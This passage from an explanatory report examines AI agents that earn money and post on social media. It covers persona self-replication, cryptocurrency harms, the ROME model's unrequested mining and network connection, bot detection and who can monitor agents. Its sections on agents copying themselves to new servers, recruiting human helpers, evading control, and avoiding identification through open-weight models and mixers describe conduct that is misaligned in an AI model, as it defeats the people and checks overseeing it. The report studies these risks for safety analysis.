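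Qu and colleagues reply that an agent does not have to earn steadily or be good at everything. It could profit from one narrow trade, or for a few months at a time, and live on reserves in between. The simulated fleet survived long pauses in its income this way, but it had been earning several times its rent beforehand. The argument therefore depends on a period of high earnings that no agent has yet been shown to achieve through ordinary work.

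### Copying a persona instead of a model

The older worry about self-replication is that a model will copy its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, and AI companies have begun to guard them. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay published in March 2026, describes something much easier to copy. An OpenClaw agent consists of the publicly available framework, a model that somebody else runs, and about 50 kilobytes of text, including its persona and instructions, that distinguish it from other agents. An agent that copies those files to another server and starts the framework there has reproduced itself, in the sense that two agents now have the same character and aims.

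The copy is small because it does not include the model, so it needs money to keep sending requests to a model company, which may notice and refuse them. An agent that also copied its weights would need expensive hardware but not a company's permission. The essay therefore rates these replicators as less dangerous than escaped models. It compares them with computer viruses, which make people lose money, time and trust but do not threaten civilisation. Viruses can still be hard to eliminate. In 2021 police from eight countries acted together against the malware Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again.

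The essay's main reason to expect escalation is evolution. Each copy can edit its files, the versions that spread best become the most common, and over time the population gets better at spreading. The simulated servers provide a rough test, because each one inherited a slightly altered "caution" setting that determined how much money it kept in reserve after paying for a new server. While income continued, the less cautious half produced new servers about 50% faster, and they did not die faster when income stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse interpret this as selection for low caution. But on day 450 the most cautious group made up 43% of the fleet and the least cautious group 40%, so the least cautious servers had not taken over. Selection on a text persona could be stronger or weaker. Most random edits to an agent's instructions would presumably make it worse at its job.

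People may help such an agent spread. *Personality self-replicators* mentions persuasion, payment and ideology as motives, and cites Conway's founder, who wants to release self-replicating agents. Followers of a popular agent could have any of these motives. Some enjoy its posts, and some hold its token and would lose money if it went silent. Others might believe that the agent can suffer, especially if it tells them so, as Truth Terminal told Ayrey. They would need only enough technical skill to install OpenClaw.

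There is some evidence that personas can recruit people in this way. *Persona self-replication experiment* discusses personas that appeared in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and persuaded some users to pass on "seed prompts", texts that would bring out the same persona in another conversation. In the experiment, a persona produced a copy of itself in a different model, Llama 3.3, and had difficulty telling the copy apart from itself. This is a weak test of likeness, since a language model can be too lenient in judging imitations of itself. Still, the result suggests that a persona might outlast the model it began in if someone is willing to move it.

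A copy of an agent does not inherit the original's position. It can make the same jokes, but it has no followers, and whoever has the password still controls the X account. If the copy also receives the key to the wallet, both programs can spend the same money, but the total does not increase. A hundred Truth Terminals would not each have been sent 1.93 million GOAT, because the gifts depended on there being one that everybody was watching. Income from fame therefore fits the growth formula badly. To multiply, an agent needs work that every copy can do, and an agent that depends on attention may be worse off if it is copied.

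### What wallets and smart contracts make harder to undo

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) consider what happens after an agent has money. They argue that cryptocurrency creates new kinds of AI harm because nobody can reverse them. Their argument also covers *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out automatically when certain conditions are met.

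Marino and Juels give the example of an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They identify three difficulties, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

*Autonomy* means that no bank or government can simply stop the scheme. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but most blockchains have no equivalent, and usually not even a contract's creator can delete it. The scheme could keep collecting money from new victims after the operator has shut the agent down. *Anonymity* means that the contract can be traced only to an address, not a name. Investigators may be unable to find the agent or tell whether an AI was involved at all, which would also make it hard to know how common such schemes are. *Automaticity* means that the contract pays by itself. People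 who do business with a criminal usually worry about being paid. Automatic payment removes that worry, so an agent could hire people who neither trust it nor know that it is an AI.

Irreversible transactions have already cost agents and their owners money. Marino and Juels cite the theft from aixbt and the case of Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent that mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. These cases support the claim about errors and attacks better than the claim about malicious agents, since the agent's side lost money in both.

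They also suggest that an agent outside anyone's control would have no bank to call either, though the paper does not develop this point. If a thief took its savings or a customer cheated it, the agent could not reverse the payment or go to court. It would also have to hold its own keys, without the protection that Ayrey gave Truth Terminal, and any stranger who wrote to it might be trying to steal them.

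Marino and Juels acknowledge several limits to their argument. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can demand identification, and the companies behind some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. The public record of transactions sometimes reveals who is behind an address. Some contracts have a built-in way to stop them, and the Ethereum blockchain has been rolled back at least once. Critics could also say that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels answer that agents can act on a larger scale and make mistakes or pursue intermediate goals that no human chose. That answer is reasonable for an agent acting alone, but the critics seem right about an operator who uses agents to run scams, because the operator could already have used the same contracts without AI.

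### The mining incident at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a model called ROME, describes the best-known case of an AI seeking resources that nobody had asked it to seek, though the case involved no social media account. ROME's developers were training it by reinforcement learning, i.e. letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for coins.

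The team first suspected a faulty configuration or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the model had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one instance it had opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. In others it had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. The task instructions did not call for these actions, and the model did not need them to complete the tasks.

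The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training a model to use tools autonomously. The actions are good evidence that the model used resources without being asked to, because two separate sets of records match and the team had at first assumed a more ordinary cause. They are much weaker evidence that the model wanted money. The researchers do not say how much was mined or who owned the wallet, and they quote none of the model's reasoning. A model that had seen mining software in its training data might run it with no plan for the coins.

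Later accounts have simplified the episode. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened covert tunnels "in order to mine crypto", but the technical report lists the tunnel connection and the mining as separate observations.

ROME began with computing power that Alibaba was paying for, and may have turned some of it into money. An agent with a funded account would start with money and use it to get computing power. Nothing in the report suggests that ROME bought a server, copied itself or kept running after a training episode ended.

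### Would a rogue agent want followers?

ROME and METR's rogue deployments both suggest an objection to the idea that social media could be a path to loss of control. An agent capable of surviving on its own could presumably commit fraud or break into computers, and either would pay better than posting jokes. It would also have good reason to avoid attention, because any of a quarter of a million followers might notice something odd, and some of them will try to rob it.

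Much of the evidence supports this objection. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may find that illegal work pays much more than legal work, even if its developer intended it to do only legal work. They think safety training reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Personality self-replicators* also expects scams and phishing to be among the first harms. An agent that breaks into other people's computers does not have to earn money to rent them, which removes the most doubtful term from the growth formula.

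But crime also exposes an agent to pursuit, because victims complain, and police and fraud teams look for whoever is responsible. METR gave this kind of pursuit as a reason to think rogue replication was out of reach in 2025. An agent that people like has less to fear from police and fraud teams, and it can ask for things that a fugitive cannot.

Publicity helps an agent most simply by attracting donors. No agent is documented to have earned nearly as much from ordinary work as Truth Terminal received in gifts. Publicity also attracts helpers, who can do what models have found hardest, such as passing an identity check, signing a lease, opening a bank account or restarting a server after a crash. Finally, publicity can bring legitimacy. A hosting company would probably hesitate longer before cutting off a famous account with a legal representative, such as Truth Terminal's foundation, than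 before removing an anonymous program.

These advantages all come from people, who can stop helping the agent. Publicity is therefore probably a poor strategy for a rogue agent trying to escape human control. Depending on people is much less of a problem for a popular agent, which never has to escape. Anyone trying to stop it would have difficulty getting its supporters to agree. Truth Terminal's foundation could decide tomorrow to turn the model off, but holders of GOAT would have a financial reason to object, and anyone with a copy of the model could start it again.

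## How AI-run accounts are detected and how often detection fails

A platform can label, limit or remove an AI-run account only after someone detects it. Detectors examine an account's profile and habits, the wording of its posts, or its links to other accounts. Some score above 95% in published tests, but scores often drop on text from newer models or on accounts from another source. AI-run accounts are probably a small minority, so even a detector that rarely mistakes a human for an AI can flag more humans than AIs.

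### Three kinds of detector

| Kind | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account features | Profile, follower counts, posting habits | A model trained on accounts labelled human or bot weighs the features | A score for each account |
| Text classifier | The wording of posts | A model measures how predictable the text is, or compares it with labelled examples | A score for each text |
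| Coordination analysis | Many accounts' posts, times, links and targets | A program measures how alike the accounts are and groups the most similar | Clusters of accounts that probably act together |

The best-known detector based on account features was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. It scored each account from 0 (human-like) to 5 (bot-like), using more than 1,000 features, including details of the account's profile, posts and contacts. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had labelled as human or bot, and it learned which combinations of features separated the two.

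A newer detector, described in *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), converts an account's history into a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and then compresses the string. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one of the same length, so the compressed size is a rough measure of how mechanical the account's habits are.

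Such features worked well on bots that repeated slogans or retweeted around the clock. A language model can write a different biography for every account and answer strangers sensibly, which removes many of the old signs. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, ran Botometer on 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Hardly any scored above the midpoint of 2.5, so Botometer missed nearly all of them. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT came out.

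### How refusal messages exposed fox8

Yang and Menczer had found those accounts because the operator carelessly let some of the bots tweet ChatGPT's refusals. These refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model", so the researchers searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Searching for even this explicit self-description therefore identified an AI-run account only about a quarter of the time.

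Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, one of which gave the "fox8" botnet its name. The researchers treated as the botnet all 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the three. Most promoted cryptocurrency, and many posted stolen selfies. On average, each followed about 13 others in the group. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts from a comparison group interested in AI.

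The refusals also revealed some of the operator's instructions. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81% came from requests for harmful or negative content. The share of malicious prompts overall may be lower, because harmless prompts rarely produce a refusal.

The researchers tested whether text detectors could have found the botnet without the refusals. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the tweets scores near zero. A classifier from OpenAI did better, with an average score of 57.7 for the bots and 48.6 for a set of human accounts. At the best threshold, its F1 score was 0.84 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are correct.

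When the researchers applied that threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some people scored highly because they had posted only one or two very short tweets, such as "Thank you" and "amen", which each scored over 60.

Fox8 is good evidence that AI-run botnets existed by early 2023, but searching posts for AI refusals finds only operators who do not check their output. Such operators still exist, and *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) documents leaked prompt instructions in the text of a more recent AI-driven influence campaign.

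### Why benchmarks made detection look easy

Detectors of the older, scripted bots often achieved nearly perfect scores. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of this success came from how researchers had put the test data together. In one popular dataset, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated humans from bots with 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. In another dataset, checking whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published model.

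Hays and colleagues then tested a model on each of ten datasets after training it on the other nine. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans identified correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored between 52% and 57% on six of the datasets, and between 77% and 84% on three that shared accounts or collection methods with other datasets.

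Detectors of accounts run by language models may have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report 98.5% accuracy on the fox8 accounts and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a set of simulated accounts. They split each dataset at random, so the detector was tested on accounts from the same botnet or simulation it had trained on. On fox8, profile data alone did as well as the full system, so the wording of posts and the ORP strings added nothing. The human accounts in that dataset also came from collections made years before ChatGPT. The detector may mostly have learned what a fox8 profile looks like, which would be little help in recognising Truth Terminal.

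*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends harder tests for bot detectors, such as training a detector on data from one election and testing it on current posts, or training it on X and testing it on the smaller network Mastodon. It also suggests comparing bots with people who post just as often, so that a detector can't succeed just by spotting busy accounts.

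Few detection tests use real accounts run by current models. In 2026, researchers were still using the fox8 botnet, whose accounts ran on a 2023 version of ChatGPT. X's restrictions on data access make it harder to collect data on newer botnets, so most of the recent evidence concerns text that researchers generated themselves.

### Text classifiers on newer models

Many text classifiers rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

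perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a language model assigns every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. AI text tends to score low because models usually generate likely words, but clichés written by people also score low. One method, Binoculars, tries to correct for this by comparing the text's perplexity with a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are under another model. Supervised classifiers instead learn the differences between human and AI text from labelled examples.

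Short posts are hard to classify with any method that averages over words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI text is on average 0.5 bits per word less surprising than human text, and that the surprisal of single words has a standard deviation of 3 bits. In a 25-word post, the average has a standard error of 3 ÷ √25, or 0.6 bits, which is larger than the 0.5-bit difference between AI and human text. Over 400 words, the standard error falls to 0.15 bits.

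In theory, combining 16 posts from one account would solve this if an AI wrote them all. But when Yang and Menczer joined each fox8 account's tweets into one text, OpenAI's classifier scored most of the results as human, possibly because ChatGPT had not written the tweets in a single session. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors on short posts about disasters, warns that the statistical cues in such posts can be weak or reversed.

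New models pose a separate difficulty because a classifier may have learned patterns specific to the models in its training data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers, Best-PAN and Best-COL, on text from models that were not in their training data. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) ran the same kind of test on CSFG, a method that examines how each sentence leads to the next.

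| Classifier | Unseen model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-PAN | GPT-5.2 | Missed 23.3% of AI texts |
| Best-PAN | Gemini 3 Pro | Missed 0.4% |
| Best-COL | GPT-5.2 | Missed 3.4% |
| Best-COL | Gemini 3 Pro | Missed 18.4% |
| CSFG | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% accuracy |
| CSFG | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92.3% accuracy |
| CSFG | GPT-5 | 68.9% accuracy |

The two classifiers in the first four rows have opposite weaknesses, so their results on one model would not have helped predict their results on the next. The miss rates also come from a test that contained only AI text, so a classifier that labeled everything as AI would have had a miss rate of zero.

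Language models also make mistakes when used as detectors. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) grouped models into three generations and had each generation judge the others' writing. The oldest detectors did little better than chance. The middle generation's accuracy fell from about 62% on text from its own generation and older models to about 58% on text from the newest. Text from Claude Opus 4.7 was the hardest in the study to detect. Detectors averaged 72.8% accuracy on it, compared with 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B.

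Detectors classify social media posts more accurately when their training data resembles the posts they are tested on. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), the accuracy of a classifier trained on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit never fell below 85%, though X was the hardest platform. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), two existing classifiers were nearly perfect on the kind of data they had trained on but substantially worse on posts from fox8.

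Training a model further on human posts generally makes its text harder to detect, according to *When Detection Fails* (2025) and *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), although the second paper still found detectable patterns.

### Links between accounts

Coordination analysis ignores whether any single account looks human and asks whether a group of accounts behaves too similarly to be independent. A simple version compares the links that two accounts have shared:

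similarity = links both shared ÷ links either shared

If one account shared 10 links and another shared 8, with 6 in common, they shared 12 different links in total, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. Two unrelated accounts usually score near zero. A program calculates this score for every pair, connects the pairs above some threshold, and looks for clusters. Researchers use the same approach with retweets, hashtags, posting times and the accounts each one replies to.

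Older campaigns were easy to find by comparing their posts, because their accounts posted nearly identical text. A language model can word the same message in many ways, and Grimme, Pohl and colleagues conclude in *Lost in Transformation* that simple measures of text similarity can no longer detect campaigns that use one.

Other links between accounts are harder to avoid. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns in which organisers had people pose as ordinary citizens, and found remarkably similar patterns in all of them. It attributes this to two things. The people behind the accounts do not believe in the cause, so they put little effort into making each persona distinctive, and a campaign by definition has to coordinate its messages. Language models weaken the first reason, because they can make personas distinctive with almost no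 effort. The second still holds. For example, the fox8 accounts looked human individually, but they all had to link to the operator's websites.

Investigators can apply this kind of analysis on a large scale. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) covers at least 17.5 million comments left over a year on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of European public broadcasters. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic. Coordination alone does not show whether software or people wrote the comments, and fans who rush to the same post can also look coordinated. The method also misses a lone agent such as Truth Terminal, because there is no cluster to find.

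### Planted messages and the 2024 election

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) used GPT to write messages, placed them in real streams of posts, and compared several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to classify text. The study then combined the scores for individual messages by user, period and topic to look for "micro-campaigns".

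Combining a classifier's scores across many posts can reveal a campaign even when single flags are unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In an ordinary hour, a topic with 200 human posts produces about 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a campaign writes 30 of the 200 posts, the expected number rises to about 36 (27 from the campaign and 8 or 9 from humans). That is far outside the normal range, so an analyst can be fairly sure that something unusual happened, even though humans wrote about a quarter of the flagged posts. This reasoning assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If a topic attracts many people who write formally, false alarms will cluster too.

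The method recovered the campaigns that Grimme had constructed. Grimme knew which messages in this test were artificial, so the results could be checked. Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and reported growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

The election result is inferred from the detector's output, since nobody has a list of which election posts an AI wrote. A constant rate of false alarms would not by itself produce a rise, which supports the finding. But the rate may have changed as the topics and the people posting changed before the election. More voters may also have been using chatbots to polish their own opinions. The finding is plausible, but the evidence would be much stronger if investigators had traced some of the suspected campaigns to an operator.

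### When most accounts are human

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly human accounts if AI-run accounts are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are AI-run, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of human accounts (its false positive rate). It flags 9,000 AI-run accounts and 49,500 of the 990,000 human accounts, or 58,500 in total. Its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that are AI-run, is 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or about 15%.

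In general, if a share b of accounts is AI-run, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate:

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps r at 90%.

| Share of accounts that are AI-run | False positive rate | Accounts flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 475,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 18,900 | 48% |
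| 1% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 90% |

The first row resembles a typical benchmark, in which half the accounts are bots. The detector looks excellent on that benchmark, but it would be unusable for automatic bans on the platform in the second row. To reach 90% precision when 1% of accounts are bots, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%.

TRACE-Bot's scores on fox8 correspond to 4 mistakes among 228 human accounts, a false positive rate of about 1.8%. On the imaginary platform, its precision would drop from 98% to about 36%, assuming it recognised other AI-run accounts as well as it did those in fox8. A test of that size is also too small to establish a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a detector with that rate will usually make no mistakes on 228 people, and so will many worse detectors. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need the detector to classify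 about 3,000 human accounts without a mistake.

Two detectors with the same accuracy can make very different errors. In *Relational Over-Regularization*, CSFG and an older method called CoCo both had 68.85% accuracy on text from GPT-5, but CSFG wrongly flagged 0.66% of human texts and CoCo about 18%. If half the test texts were human, CSFG caught about 38% of the AI texts and CoCo about 56%. At these rates, if only 1% of texts were AI-written, about 37% of the texts CSFG flagged would be AI-written, compared with about 3% for CoCo.

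A platform can improve precision by requiring a second kind of evidence. Suppose another detector also catches 90% of AI-run accounts and wrongly flags 2% of humans, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. Both detectors then flag 8,100 AI-run accounts and 990 humans, for a precision of 89%. In practice the mistakes are probably related. For example, a small business that schedules formal posts every morning could look artificial to both a text classifier and a timing test.

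The precision a detector needs depends on how its results are used. Banning 49,500 people to remove 9,000 AI-run accounts would be unreasonable. But if a team examines accounts by hand or asks their owners for identification, a list in which one account in seven is AI-run is much better than a random sample with one in a hundred.

### Why prevalence estimates disagree

Published estimates of how many accounts are fake or automated vary widely. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company put bots at less than 5% of its "monetizable" users, and Musk said the figure was much higher. Wang and colleagues cite research that found bot-like characteristics in 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (November 2026) reported that at busy times in Georgia's race for governor, including debate week, up to one in four replies on X came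 from accounts that Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation, classified as inauthentic.

These figures could all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Twitter counted users and Cyabra counted replies. If 2% of accounts reply 16 times as often as everyone else, they write about a quarter of all replies. Cyabra's figure also describes peak periods in one political contest. "Inauthentic", "automated" and "AI-run" are different categories, since a person can run a fake account by hand and a weather bot can be automated without being deceptive. Cyabra did not determine who operated the accounts.

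Errors in detection can also account for much of an estimate. In the imaginary platform above, the detector flags 5.85% of accounts when only 1% are AI-run. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)

With f at 5%, the formula gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1%. But if f is 4%, the same 5.85% implies a true share of about 2.2%. When AI-run accounts are rare, a small change in the assumed false positive rate can double the estimate, and a reader who does not know a vendor's error rates cannot correct the vendor's estimate. If Yang and Menczer had not checked their 815 flagged accounts, they could have reported that 41% of Twitter users are bots.

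The organisations that publish estimates also have a financial interest in the results, since companies that sell detection benefit if the problem looks large and platforms that sell advertising benefit if it looks small. Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how common bots are.

### How well people recognise AI accounts

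Human judgement is the usual check on a detector, but people are not very good at spotting AI-run accounts either. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily tell what the fox8 accounts were when looking at them one at a time. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed participants Reddit posts, each followed by two conversations of the same length and structure, and asked which conversation was human. It concludes that language models can generate realistic discussions between several users. Someone scrolling through a feed has a harder task than those participants, who knew that one of the two conversations was artificial. But a suspicious user can look through an account's profile and history, which the participants could not see.

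People also mistake human accounts for bots. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. This is a problem for detectors too, because many are trained on labels that people assigned by hand.

A recent rumour suggests how readily people interpret an opponent's silence. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity when it examined viral claims that strikes on data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. The viral posts had pointed to accounts supporting the AfD in Germany, Reform UK and the American MAGA movement.

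Spelling mistakes are no more reliable as a clue because, as Ayrey pointed out, language models make them too.

### AI text is not proof of autonomy

Even a text classifier that never made a mistake would only identify whether a person or an AI worded a post. It could not identify who decided to publish it, whom to answer or how to spend the money. It would give the same score to Harbour Clerk and to a person who pastes a chatbot's shipping jokes into X. It would correctly classify every comment in the Zurich team's Reddit experiment as AI-written, but would not detect that a researcher had approved each one. It would also not flag an agent that only reposted jokes by humans, even if software chose every joke and nobody checked the result.

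Investigators therefore look for other signs. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at Clemson University found at least 686 propaganda accounts posing as real people. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reported that the campaign used language models to answer political posts on X "seemingly autonomously". A researcher told DW that nobody could be reading another such network's tweets before they went out, because someone would have caught the many mistakes. She added that one person could easily be running the network.

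Her argument is reasonable, and the fox8 refusals support the same conclusion about that botnet, since an operator who read the tweets would probably not have approved an apology from ChatGPT. Uncorrected mistakes are evidence that no human was approving posts, but a careless person could have let the same mistakes through. Nor do they show that an AI chose the candidate to attack, the accounts to reply to or the websites to promote. Posting times do not prove that an AI was acting on its own either, as the attempt to measure autonomy on Moltbook showed. Outsiders have even less evidence when an AI-run account makes no obvious mistakes.

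## Who can monitor agents' accounts, money and computing

The companies that provide services to an agent have more evidence about it than an outsider reading its posts. The social platform keeps login records, the model company receives the agent's prompts, the hosting company carries its traffic, and an exchange may have a copy of its operator's passport. No single company sees the whole operation, and most of them earn money from it. Together they could monitor an agent that discloses what it is, and they can make a covert network more expensive to run. They can do much less about an agent that uses an open model, pays in cryptocurrency and has no operator.

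### What each party can see and stop

| Party | Evidence it holds | What it can stop | Costs and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Login records, internet addresses, posting software, views | Posts, replies, payouts | Wrongful bans cost it users; fake accounts inflate its engagement figures |
| Model company | Prompts, outputs, tool requests, billing details | Access to its own models | Reviewing prompts is expensive and intrusive; agents are paying customers |
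| Hosting company | Payment details, traffic, processor use | The server | Small margins; complaints from victims push it to act |
| Exchange or payment firm | Legal identity, deposits, withdrawals | Conversion into cash, sometimes the balance itself | Trading earns fees; money-laundering law punishes neglect |
| Blockchain analyst | Every transfer on a public blockchain | Nothing directly | Sells findings to exchanges and police |
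| Outside researcher | Public posts and whatever a platform releases | Nothing directly | Data is expensive; striking findings are easier to publish |

The model company has the best evidence of who made the decisions. Each request from Harbour Clerk, the invented joke account, contains Dana's persona, the checklist, and the results of recent tool calls. If every draft goes straight to the posting tool, probably nobody is approving posts, whereas corrections from Dana between drafts show that somebody is. OpenAI relied on records of this kind to describe how people had used ChatGPT in the data-centre campaign.

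An operator can avoid leaving this evidence by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. A model the size of Truth Terminal's, with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Most people would rent a server to run it, and the hosting company would see heavy processor use but ordinarily no prompts. The same model takes up 35 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and can then run on a powerful desktop computer at home, where no company sees it.

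Hosting companies can catch odd behaviour, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did with ROME, but they have little reason to investigate a customer who causes no trouble. If checking a new customer's identity cost $2, for example, it would take a fifth of the first month's revenue from a $10-a-month server.

Platforms have mixed motives for acting against fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that competition will not make them act, because fake accounts add to the engagement that brings in revenue, and users who cannot recognise a good fake will not leave because of it. They suggest that regulators require constant monitoring for improbable coordination, with public audits. Platforms that refused would lose access to app stores or advertising markets. They concede that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes.

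### Harbour Clerk from sign-up to server bill

The table follows Harbour Clerk from its first login to its first server bill, assuming that Dana takes the most convenient route each time.

| Step | Usual route | Who learns Dana's legal name? | Route that avoids this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the X account | An email address, perhaps a phone number | Nobody, necessarily | None needed |
| Buying model access | A payment card | The card issuer and probably the model company | An open-weight model, or a reseller that takes cryptocurrency |
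| Creating a wallet | Software generates the keys | Nobody | None needed |
| Receiving $20 from a reader | A transfer to the wallet's address | Nobody | None needed |
| Moving the $20 to a bank | An account at an exchange | The exchange and the bank | Spending the cryptocurrency directly |
| Paying for the server | A payment card | The card issuer and probably the host | A host that takes cryptocurrency |

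If Dana takes the usual route, several companies know who she is, but X may not, because the human-managed account it requires her to link to can be under a pseudonym.

If Harbour Clerk publishes its wallet address, a blockchain analyst can follow the $20 from the reader to the wallet and then to an exchange's address. Only the exchange can connect that deposit to Dana, and it would normally share that information with the police but not with a journalist or researcher. So Harbour Clerk can look anonymous to everyone on X even though the police could trace it fairly easily.

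The last column of the table describes an agent that never has to show identification. Such an agent becomes more practical as more businesses accept stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar or another currency. Marino and Juels describe x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, so agents can buy things without converting their money first. This is still difficult, since Tenner reported getting stuck before anyone asked it for identification.

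### Why the ledger cannot show who gave the order

An analyst can see that Harbour Clerk's $20 moved but not whether Dana or the model moved it. A blockchain payment names a sender's address, a recipient's address and an amount, and carries a digital signature made with the sender's private key. Computers on the network check it with a calculation of this form:

verify(public key, transaction, signature) = true or false

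The signature calculation doesn't depend on who or what used the key. Many wallets also use a method in which the same key and the same transaction always produce the same signature, so the public record is identical whether Dana clicks "send" or the model calls a payment tool to send the same transaction.

Analysts can look for patterns instead, such as payments made within a second of a price change. These patterns suggest that software is involved, but it could be a simple trading script rather than an AI agent, and a person can also schedule payments in advance. Timing was an unreliable guide to autonomy on Moltbook for the same reasons. Keys sealed in hardware are a partial exception, because it can be possible to verify that no person had access to them.

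Keeping a wallet's keys on Dana's own server also removes a company that could have refused a payment. With a custodial wallet, a firm holds the keys and can demand identification. Marino and Juels note that an agent could get around the remaining checks by using exchanges in countries without identity rules, stablecoins whose issuers do few checks, or mixers, which pool many people's coins to obscure who paid whom.

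Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens without knowing whether a human or a model controls the address, which makes freezing more useful here than any test for AI. But criminals still launder money through stablecoins, which Marino and Juels take as a sign that freezing has limits. They would also like developers to adapt fraud detection to agents and build kill switches into the smart contracts that agents create. A kill switch would protect operators from expensive mistakes, but dishonest operators could leave it out.

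### What European law makes agents disclose

Labels are the easiest proposal to carry out, and the EU's AI Act now requires them for many agents. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Makers of generative AI systems must also mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

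In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) lists "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems that must tell people they are dealing with an AI. An agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A line in the terms and conditions or a watermark that only software can read does not satisfy the rule. The agent must identify itself at the first interaction and again if someone asks what it is.

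It is less clear whether these duties bind Dana. The duty to build in disclosure falls on the *provider*, who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A *deployer*, who uses a system, has narrower duties, including labelling AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The labelling duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

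Someone who assembles an agent from an open-source framework and a rented model could arguably be either its provider or its deployer. If Dana is only a deployer, she is exempt as long as she runs Harbour Clerk as a hobby and earns no regular income from it. This exemption covers only deployers, so it does not apply if she is the provider. The supplier of an open-source component that is not itself an AI system has no duty under these rules.

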